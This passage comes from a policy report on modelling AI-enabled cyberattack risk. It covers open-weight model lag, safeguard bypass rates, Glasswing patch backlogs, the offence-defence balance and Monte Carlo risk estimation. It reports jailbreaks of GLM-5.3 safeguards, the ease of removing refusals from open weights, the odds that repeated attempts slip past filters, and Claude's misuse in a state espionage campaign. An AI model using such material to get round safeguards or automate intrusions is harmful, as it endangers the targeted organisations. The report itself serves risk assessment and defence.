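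The length of this head start depended on how quickly other developers caught up. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, put Chinese AI about seven months behind and predicted a Chinese model at Mythos's level by November 2026 or sooner. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 in late August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. For this skill, the head start lasted less than five months.

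Attackers got access to a closed model of similar ability even sooner. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview, and that it did slightly better on AISI's expert-level tasks (71.4% against 68.6%). One company's restriction therefore delays a capability only until a competitor offers it more widely, and after that safeguards are the main obstacle.

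Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the best models' horizon grows by about 7% in two weeks, so the delay barely changes a projection.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on simulated networks, such as the one in The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company. It concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier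 by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Later measurements of GLM-5.3 differ on whether the gap is still narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines several tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made its own estimate, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

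| Open-weight model | Measurement | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined index | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST, in The Straits Times | About 4 months |
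| Open models in general | Lyptus, in The Decoder | 5.7 months |

AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks, but other testers also find a larger gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to reliability over long operations than to security knowledge.

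Even for one model, the lag depends on what the modeller compares. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It also completed the attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But on ExploitBench it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. The lag is therefore three months, five months or unknown, and a modeller should use the measurement closest to the attack in question. For ransomware that has to cross a whole network, that is probably the five-month lag from the simulated networks.

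### Converting a lag into a time horizon

A group of attackers with a lag of L months has the time horizon that the best models had L months ago. If that horizon grows exponentially with doubling time T, then:

**H_group(t) = H_best(t − L) = H_best(t) × 2^(−L ÷ T)**

The table gives the group's horizon as a share of the best models' horizon, using AISI's two estimates of the doubling time.

| Lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
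|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 71% |
| 7 months | 36% | 55% |
| 12 months | 17% | 35% |

If the best models have a ten-hour horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, attackers with the leading open-weight model have a horizon of 3.6 to 5.5 hours. Faster progress widens this gap in ability but doesn't give defenders more time, because attackers still reach each level L months after the best models do.

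The 12-month row applies to attackers who run a model on their own computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, far too many for an ordinary home machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year. Attackers who rent larger machines don't have to wait for these smaller models.

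### Why the lag may not stay constant

AISI's figures show that the lag can change by several months within a year. It could also change abruptly, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

After such a jump, the formula can greatly overestimate the horizon of a group that lags behind. Suppose the best models had a two-hour horizon five months ago. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have about 4.2 hours today, and a group five months behind would have 48% of that, or two hours. If a new release then multiplied the best horizon by four, to 17 hours, the formula would put the group's horizon at eight hours, although it would still be two. When estimating current horizons, a modeller can avoid this error by looking up the horizon the best models actually had five months ago. For a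 projection, the modeller still has to guess how long open-weight developers will take to copy the jump.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after less than five months, but Barry estimates that GLM-5.3's overall ability is at the level of closed models from before Mythos.

The lag may also depend on access to closed models, because developers can train their own models on a closed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry raised the same suspicion about GLM-5.2. Neither report proves that distillation took place. If it did, restricting the best closed models would keep attackers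 off the developer's service and also lengthen the lag, because outsiders would have fewer outputs to copy.

Most published figures give the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. If a model is four months behind at release and its successor arrives three months later, attackers are almost seven months behind just before the successor appears, and 5.5 months behind on average over those three months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead counts the entire gap that each open model closes on its release date. One of its figures for Kimi K2.5 is therefore ten months, although the model itself was not that far behind.

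For these reasons, a range of perhaps three to ten months is safer for the lag than a single value. The modeller should also make long lags more likely after a jump in the best models' capability, because a simulation that draws the lag and the jump independently will too often give attackers the new capability immediately.

### Safeguards as a probability of access

For a closed model, the modeller can represent safeguards by a probability of access, *a*, which is the chance that an attacker gets the model's full help. Attackers who don't get it can fall back on an open-weight model:

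**P(success) = a × P(success with closed model) + (1 − a) × P(success with open-weight model)**

Suppose an attack succeeds 6% of the time with the closed model and 4% with the open-weight one. If *a* is 10%, the overall rate is 4.2%. Perfect safeguards would lower it only to 4%, so safeguards on closed models prevent less harm as open-weight models catch up.

The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is not enough to calculate *a*. If safeguards stop 95% of attempts to begin an attack, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. But if an attack takes 50 requests and each has a 95% chance of passing, only 8% of attacks will run without interruption. Developers can also ban users whose requests look suspicious.

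For open-weight models, *a* is close to 1. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone with the weights can also permanently weaken a model's refusals.

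Safeguards on closed models have failed too, so some attackers have not had to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that Anthropic reported the campaign that autumn, and describes it as the first large-scale cyber espionage conducted almost entirely by AI.

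The campaign proves that *a* was above zero for a state-sponsored group, but estimating its value would require knowing how many other groups tried and failed, and how many succeeded without Anthropic noticing. A hobbyist would probably have a lower *a* than a group with a state's staff and patience. The 80–90% figure is more informative about the number of attempts than about their success rate, which it doesn't measure. A team that does only 10–20% of the work could run five to ten times as many operations if its own time were the only limit.

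SaferAI's risk models leave out safeguards, which amounts to setting *a* to 1. This avoids relying on an estimate of *a* that a single new way around an AI model's safeguards can suddenly make obsolete. It also shows developers the risk without safeguards, which they need to know when deciding how strong those safeguards should be. But it overstates the harm from closed models and treats a well-guarded model as no safer than an unguarded one. It is better to run the risk model twice, once with *a* set to 1 and once with a range of estimates, because the difference between the results is the harm that the safeguards prevent.

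### How long attackers take to adopt a model

Some criminals take time to start using a new model after they can get it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market to shorten this delay by offering open-weight models as a service, which would spare criminals the technical work. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also thinks attackers adapt quickly, and says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week.

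The evidence from GLM-5.3 is less clear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing more than a month after the weights came out that there was little public evidence of any change. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and more reported hacks, Lambert still largely held this view, but nervously. The timing would fit an adoption delay of about two months, but disclosures also rise when defenders search harder.

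Lambert also cites a test in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and make money from the files.

Since a group of attackers doesn't switch all at once, a modeller can estimate the share using the model *m* months after it becomes available:

**share = 1 − 2^(−m ÷ A)**

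Here A is the time it takes half the group to adopt the model. If A is six months, 29% use the model after three months and 75% after a year. If open-weight models reach a capability five months after the best closed model, then one year after the closed model reaches it, attackers will have had seven months to adopt it and about 55% will be using it.

### Cost and willingness

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack takes about 100 million tokens. That would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. AISI's figures for a run of the same length are far lower, at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy costs about $230 per 100 million tokens. Costs from actual runs are the better input because Aldasoro and colleagues'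 estimates may not allow for the discounts that developers give on text a model rereads, which makes up much of a long run.

The cost of each success depends on the success rate as well as the cost per run. At $46 per run and a 5% success rate, each success costs $920 on average, while a $230 run that works half the time costs $460 per success. Some costs also don't recur with each victim. Epoch AI put the cost of a working Firefox exploit at roughly $1,000, which adds about $1 per target if a criminal uses it against 1,000 people.

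For criminals who want money, the modeller can compare the cost of an attempt with the expected payment. A 2% chance of a $100,000 ransom is worth $2,000 per attempt. A gang that paid $5,000 for each attempt would lose money unless the AI raised its success rate above 5%. At $230 per attempt, the AI would be a minor expense, and the gang's time and the risk of arrest would probably matter more.

This calculation doesn't work for states, which Aldasoro and colleagues describe as seeking intelligence, disruption or strategic advantage. A state may run an espionage campaign whatever it costs, but hold back from sabotaging a power grid for fear of retaliation. Its willingness to attack can change suddenly if a war begins, regardless of changes in AI.

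Willingness is also hard to estimate for people who can attack only with AI's help. Today's skilled hackers can earn a legal living in security, so the share of them who turn to crime may not predict the share among newcomers without those skills. Suppose that 55% of the roughly one million attackers at OC1 have adopted a model that would let them run ransomware attacks. If 0.1% of these adopters are willing to do so, there are 550 new attackers, compared with 5,500 if 1% are willing. Changing the open-weight lag from seven months to four would raise either number by only about 40%.

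## Modelling how defenders respond

SaferAI's risk models hold defences fixed, which is part of Fabien Roger's objection. Such models will overstate losses if firms respond by spending more on security, or if software makers use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

A model with fixed defences can also misjudge which firms bear the losses. Suppose ransomware gangs make 10,000 attempts a year on large firms and 10,000 on small ones, and 5% succeed against each group, for a total of 1,000 victims. Large firms then buy AI-based defences that halve the success rate against them. If half of the attempts on large firms move to small ones, the total falls only to 875, and the number of small firms among the victims rises from 500 to 750. A model with fixed defences would overstate the total by 14% and understate the harm to small firms by a third.

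### The life of one vulnerability

The ransomware attack in the first section began with a flaw in a firm's remote-login server. Someone has to find such a flaw before anyone can use or repair it, and this can take years. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that the flaw behind an exploit becomes public an average of 6.9 years after its initial discovery. Writing a working exploit after finding a flaw took a median of 22 days.

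A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's makers, who write a patch, whereas an attacker keeps it secret. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention in which the researcher publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes first. The delay gives users time to update before attackers can use the published details to find the flaw.

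Each user then has to install the patch. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. Some users never get a patch. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in software that the vendor no longer maintains. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes another gap, in which developers fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version. Such gaps are now easy to find, though they used to be very hard to find.

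The exposure window is the time from when a working exploit exists to when the firm installs the patch. If the firm installs the patch first, the window is zero. In the table, day 0 is the day the patch comes out. The exploit times are close to averages that IAPS gives for 2025 (23 days) and April 2026 (20 hours), and the other figures are invented. The last column is based on an assumed 1% chance of a successful attack on each day the window is open.

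| | Exploit works | Firm installs patch | Exposure window | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Day 23 | Day 60 | 37 days | 31% |
| AI speeds up attackers only | Day 1 | Day 60 | 59 days | 45% |
| AI speeds up both | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days | 25% |

When AI speeds up both sides, the window shrinks to 29 days because defenders save 30 days and attackers only 22. But if AI also lets attackers try twice as many firms, and the daily chance of a successful attack rises to 2%, the chance of a successful attack during the window is 44%. A modeller who tracks only the window's length would wrongly report an improvement.

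Once exploits arrive within a day of the patch, attackers can gain almost nothing more by being faster, but defenders can still cut weeks from their exposure by patching sooner. The exception is a zero-day, where an attacker who has an exploit 60 days before the patch comes out has 90 days to use it even against the faster firm, which takes 30 days to patch.

The 20-hour average for 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2018, probably exaggerates how fast exploitation has become. It covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited or for which someone has published an exploit. If the averages group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 flaws also had at most four months to appear in the data, so slower cases are missing.

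### Whether defenders can use up the flaws

The most hopeful argument for defenders is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and that its makers can search it before attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, put this into a formula. If a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, the expected number that only attackers know is:

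**zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

For a program with 100 flaws, and equal effort on both sides:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so better tools mostly help attackers. Once each side finds more than half, further improvements help defenders close off flaws faster than attackers gain new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can fill them.

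The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. Ablon and Bogart's data suggest that human researchers came close to this. Outsiders had found under 1% of the flaws in a private stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% over the full 14 years. At those rates, a defender who repairs a flaw seldom takes it away from an attacker. The overlap may be low because people who build secret exploits search differently from people who report flaws.

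AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, because both sides can run the same models. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap favours defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Linus Torvalds said in May 2026 that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same flaws. These duplicates are only indirect evidence of greater overlap, since they come from people who report flaws and not from attackers.

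Developers keep adding flaws as they write new code, and the number that can be found, N, depends on the search tools. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but they leave open whether the number will fall again. If repeated searches with one model found fewer and fewer flaws, that would be evidence that the stock of flaws it can find is shrinking, though a stronger model might find others.

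The least realistic assumption is that a flaw disappears when defenders find it. Suppose each side independently finds 80 of the 100 flaws, but defenders have repaired only ten. Attackers can then use 72 flaws on average, compared with 16 if defenders had repaired every flaw they found.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing provides the best public evidence on this difference. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November 2026, it stood as follows:

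| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217, with only 15 added in the previous two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix. The larger count is the better input for a model. Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, quietly repaired in their own products, or measures how many users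 have installed the patches.

The pace of repair is more worrying than the total. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count of patched flaws was 421 in early September. The increase to 629 averages about 26 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, while Anthropic's models were adding roughly 1,500 candidates a week. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken or duplicates and many may be recent.

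Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases, and a modeller who applied it to every flaw would greatly underestimate the exposure window.

Maintainers are short of time. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, of which 11 have only one or two maintainers. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to 70. If a team receives 70 reports a month and can handle 30, its backlog grows by 40 a month, and after six months a new report waits eight months for its turn.

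A team in that position can still protect its users if it deals with the worst flaws first, but AI's severity ratings are a poor guide to which flaws are worst. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The quality of the reports also varies. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's open-source scanner. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that only one was invalid and 11 were duplicates. But VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

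Organisations repair flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic says that business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Having a person verify each finding before reporting it may also help. Cornelißen's own outlet does this in a small search of open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. A model should therefore use different repair times for commercial, open-source and industrial software.

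VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. It may equally be a sign that the programme is working, since it aims to repair flaws before attackers use them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the exploitation rate for similar flaws found by others.

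Flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed become riskier as attackers get similar models. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may have been less sudden than it looks, but other people are clearly finding many of the same flaws. A modeller who gives defenders a head start, such as the four months in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, should apply it to the flaws they can write and install patches for in that time, not to all the flaws they can find.

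### Which side gains more

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects arguments about whether digital conflict favours attack or defence and considers how AI might change each one. It lists 44 expected effects and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. This gives modellers a reason to adjust each attack step separately instead of multiplying every loss by the same offence-defence factor.

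Aldasoro and colleagues think that costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. Making it cheaper to search for weaknesses therefore helps the attacker more, even if both sides adopt AI at the same speed. The argument is strongest for the first step of an attack, because an attacker who is inside has to complete every remaining step undetected, and the defender needs to notice only one.

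Lohn has also warned about defence in depth, the practice of placing several barriers between an attacker and the target. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the concern as this strategy breaking down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. If a network has three barriers and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on one network are not really independent, because an attack that failed once will probably fail again unless the attacker learns from the failure. Lohn is worried about attackers that do learn.

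The speed of AI adoption probably varies more among defenders than between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers who replace scarce skilled labour with AI could launch far more attacks on organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. An article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that automation changes least for state attacks on major targets, because the networks of large, rich organisations produce more data, which improves AI-based defences. Both can be right, in which case the gap between strong and weak targets would widen. However, the Lawfare evidence runs only to early 2025, before the models that completed AISI's simulated attacks.

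Access programmes could narrow the gap. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that customers could have the model scan their code and suggest patches without being able to prompt it directly. Building the model into ordinary security products would spare small firms from having to learn to use it. But suggested patches don't help a hospital that can't take its machines offline to install them.

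### AI attackers on defended networks

A risk model needs an estimate of how often an AI attacker succeeds against active defenders, and there is little evidence to base one on. Nobody responded to alerts on Zero Energy, and Irregular's tests showed almost no progress in evasion. Weiss's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could attack well-defended systems.

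IAPS mentions AI agents that outperformed human penetration testers on live networks. Live networks are more realistic than a simulation, but finding more weaknesses is a different task from evading a security team. IAPS also describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to compromise hundreds of servers at nine Mexican government organisations in under two months. The case shows that such attacks can work on real networks, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

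Until better tests exist, a modeller can treat the attack as a race. If defenders take R hours on average to detect and stop an intrusion, and their response times follow an exponential distribution, an attacker who needs T hours finishes first with probability:

**P(no effective response) = e^(−T ÷ R)**

The median solution time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Against defenders who take 24 hours on average to respond, the older model would finish first 17% of the time and the newer one 53%, even though the newer model is no stealthier. If AI cut the defenders' average to 12 hours, the newer model's chance would fall to 28%. The 24-hour and 12-hour averages are invented, and a real intruder may slow down to avoid raising alarms. Testing one attacking model against security teams of different speeds would show whether the formula is roughly right.

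### Putting feedback into the model

To include feedback, a modeller can write each quantity as a multiple of its baseline value and link the quantities:

- **success = u × defence^(−e)**, where u is the uplift from AI against unchanged defences, and e is how strongly defence spending lowers success.
- **attempts = success^a**, where a is how strongly higher profits attract more attempts.
- **defence = loss^s**, where s is how strongly losses raise spending.
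- **loss = attempts × success**, if the damage per success stays the same.

Together, these give:

**loss = u^((1 + a) ÷ (1 + e × s × (1 + a)))**

The table shows the loss as a multiple of the baseline for two sizes of uplift. The values of a, e and s are illustrative, and the formula works only while the success rate stays well below 100%.

| Feedback included | AI doubles success | AI raises success tenfold |
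|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10 |
| Attackers only (a = 0.5) | 2.8 | 32 |
| Defenders only (e = s = 0.5) | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Both (a = e = s = 0.5) | 2.1 | 12 |
| Both, stronger defence (a = 0.5, e = s = 1) | 1.5 | 4.0 |

With moderate feedback on both sides, the loss is close to the figure without feedback, because attackers try more often but each attempt succeeds less often than it would against unchanged defences. Firms spend about 46% more on security when AI doubles the success rate of attacks. The loss figure leaves out this spending, although it is also a cost of AI-enabled attacks.

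The table gives the level at which losses settle once defenders have had time to adjust. If each year's spending depends on the previous year's losses, doubling attackers' success in the fourth case raises losses to 2.8 times the baseline in the first year, then 1.9, 2.2 and 2.1 times in the next three. A model that calculates only the final level would leave out the first-year peak.

Easy targets can also run out. Suppose 10,000 firms have the same unpatched server, every attack on an unpatched server succeeds, and each victim patches its server afterwards. If gangs choose from the original list at random, 5,000 attacks hit about 3,900 different firms and 50,000 attacks hit about 9,900. Ten times as many attacks produce only about 2.5 times as many victims. However, new flaws expose more firms, so a modeller has to compare the number of newly exposed firms each month with the number that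 install patches.

Modellers have some data for the exposure window, including exploit times, patch counts from Glasswing and the survey of industrial operators. They have much less on how quickly ordinary firms install patches, and RAND's figures on overlapping discoveries come from a time when people did most of the searching. The exponents a, e and s are even harder to measure. Insurers could estimate e by comparing claims from clients that did and did not adopt a defence, although careful firms differ in other ways too. Past changes in ransom payments might give a rough value for a, and security budgets after large breaches might give one for s. In the table, raising e and s from 0.5 to 1 reduces by two-thirds the loss from a tenfold uplift, so modellers who include feedback should report results for a wide range of these values.

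## Running the simulation and reading its output

Once a modeller has a best guess and a range for each risk factor, a simulation combines random values from the ranges many thousands of times and counts how often each result occurs. Multiplying only the best guesses would give a single figure for the annual loss, with no indication of how wrong it could be. Multiplying all the highest values would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to reach their extremes together. Before running the simulation, the modeller has to specify which inputs influence which others. SaferAI's researchers do this with a Bayesian network.

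### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. In SaferAI's network for ransomware against small firms, arrows lead from the scores on Cybench and BountyBench to the number of groups, the number of attempts, the success rate of each step and the damage, and from these to the annual loss. When a new AI model does better on the tests, the analyst changes the score, and every distribution that depends on it changes too. An analyst who is unsure of the score can spread the probability over several levels.

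An analyst can also work backwards from a result to its likely cause. Suppose a fifth of attackers have an AI system that raises their success rate from 5% to 14%, and all attackers make the same number of attempts. The fifth with AI then carry out 41% of the successful attacks:

**0.2 × 14% ÷ (0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 5%) = 41%**

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this diagnostic reasoning and counts it among the main advantages of Bayesian networks. SaferAI's network supports only some diagnostic reasoning. For example, it can't give the probability that one step succeeded given that another did, because the experts supplied only the probabilities needed to calculate how likely the whole attack is to succeed.

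The diagram also leaves out methods that nobody thought of. A "leak" term would account for them by adding a small chance of success. In the earlier example of a step with two independent methods, a 5% leak would raise the success rate from 51% to 53%. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which slightly understates attackers' success.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The network specifies how the inputs combine, and a Monte Carlo simulation calculates the result. The first step is to turn each estimate into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can be skewed in either direction. In an earlier example, an expert put the chance of gaining administrator rights at 60%, with 80% confidence that the true value was between 40% and 75%. A beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5 fits this well,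 since it peaks at 60% and has 79% of its probability in that range.

Quantities such as the number of groups have no natural upper limit, so the researchers use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. Its mean is:

**mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6**

With a minimum of 100 groups, a most likely value of 200 and a maximum of 600, the mean is 250. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above that value than below it.

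The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the small-firm ransomware scenario), and the results form the output distribution.

Each draw takes all its values from one expert. This matters because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Suppose one expert estimates 100 groups and a 5% success rate, and another estimates 300 groups and 15%. At 50 attempts per group and $1 million per success, the first expert's loss is $250 million and the second's is $2.25 billion, an average of $1.25 billion. If the computer chose an expert separately for each value, half the draws would pair one expert's number of groups with the other's success rate. Those draws would give $750 million, which matches neither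 expert's estimates, and the overall average would fall to $1 billion.

More draws make the output smoother, but they can't correct a bad estimate. They also don't show how much losses vary from year to year. In SaferAI's models, the spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the inputs, so the output supports a claim such as "there is a 90% chance that the *expected* annual loss is above $1 billion". For common crimes, the difference between actual and expected losses is small. If attackers average 500 independent successes a year, the actual number will usually be between about 455 and 545. For an attack expected once in 50 years, most years have no loss, but a year when the attack succeeds has an enormous one.

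Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. SaferAI's researchers use both, and fit their distributions to experts' answers where they lack such data. A beta distribution is easy to update when data become available. Parameters of 7 and 5 are about equivalent to 12 observed attempts, of which seven succeeded. If investigators study 20 real intrusions and find that attackers gained administrator rights in eight, the new parameters are 15 and 17, and the mean falls from 58% to 47%.

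### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year at an attack with four steps. The first three steps each succeed 50% of the time and the last succeeds 40% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. At $1 million per success, the annual loss is:

**200 × 50 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) × $1 million = $500 million**

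As AI improves, each doubling of its time horizon raises the odds of success at every step by 15%. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a step with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1. After one doubling its odds are 1.15, which is a 53.5% chance. Raising the odds never takes the chance of success past 100%, as repeatedly raising the chance itself by 15% eventually would.

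The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time and projects 24 months ahead. The lower rows add a five-month delay before attackers get each new capability, then 30% more groups and 20% more attempts per group.

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in 24 months | 3 | 5.1 |
| Success at each of the first three steps | 60% | 67% |
| Success at the last step | 50% | 58% |
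| Success of the whole attack | 11.1% | 17.4% |
| The same, with a five-month delay | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Annual loss, with the delay | $0.95 billion | $1.40 billion |
| Annual loss, with the delay and more groups and attempts | $1.48 billion | $2.18 billion |

The whole attack becomes two to three times as likely to succeed, although no single step improves dramatically. The access delay removes a little over a quarter of the increase in the success rate.

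Jackson and colleagues recommend changing one input at a time to see which matters most. Here, switching from the slower doubling time to the faster one raises the delayed success rate from 9.5% to 14.0%. With the faster doubling time, letting each doubling raise the odds by 30% instead of 15% increases the rate from 14.0% to 27.0%. The link between capability and success therefore matters more than the speed of progress, but there are hardly any data on that link.

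#### Dividing the increase among the factors

With the slower doubling time, the loss rises by $983 million, from $500 million to $1,483 million. Changing only the success rate would add $451 million, only the number of groups $150 million, and only the attempts $100 million, for a total of $701 million. The other $282 million comes from the factors rising together, so it can't be attributed to any one of them.

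Logarithms remove this leftover because they turn multiplication into addition. The loss rises by a factor of 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.90 = 2.97, and the logarithms of the three factors add up exactly to the logarithm of 2.97. Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by that total.

| Factor | Share of the increase, 8-month doubling | Share of the increase, 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 24% | 18% |
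| Attempts per group | 17% | 12% |
| Probability of success | 59% | 70% |
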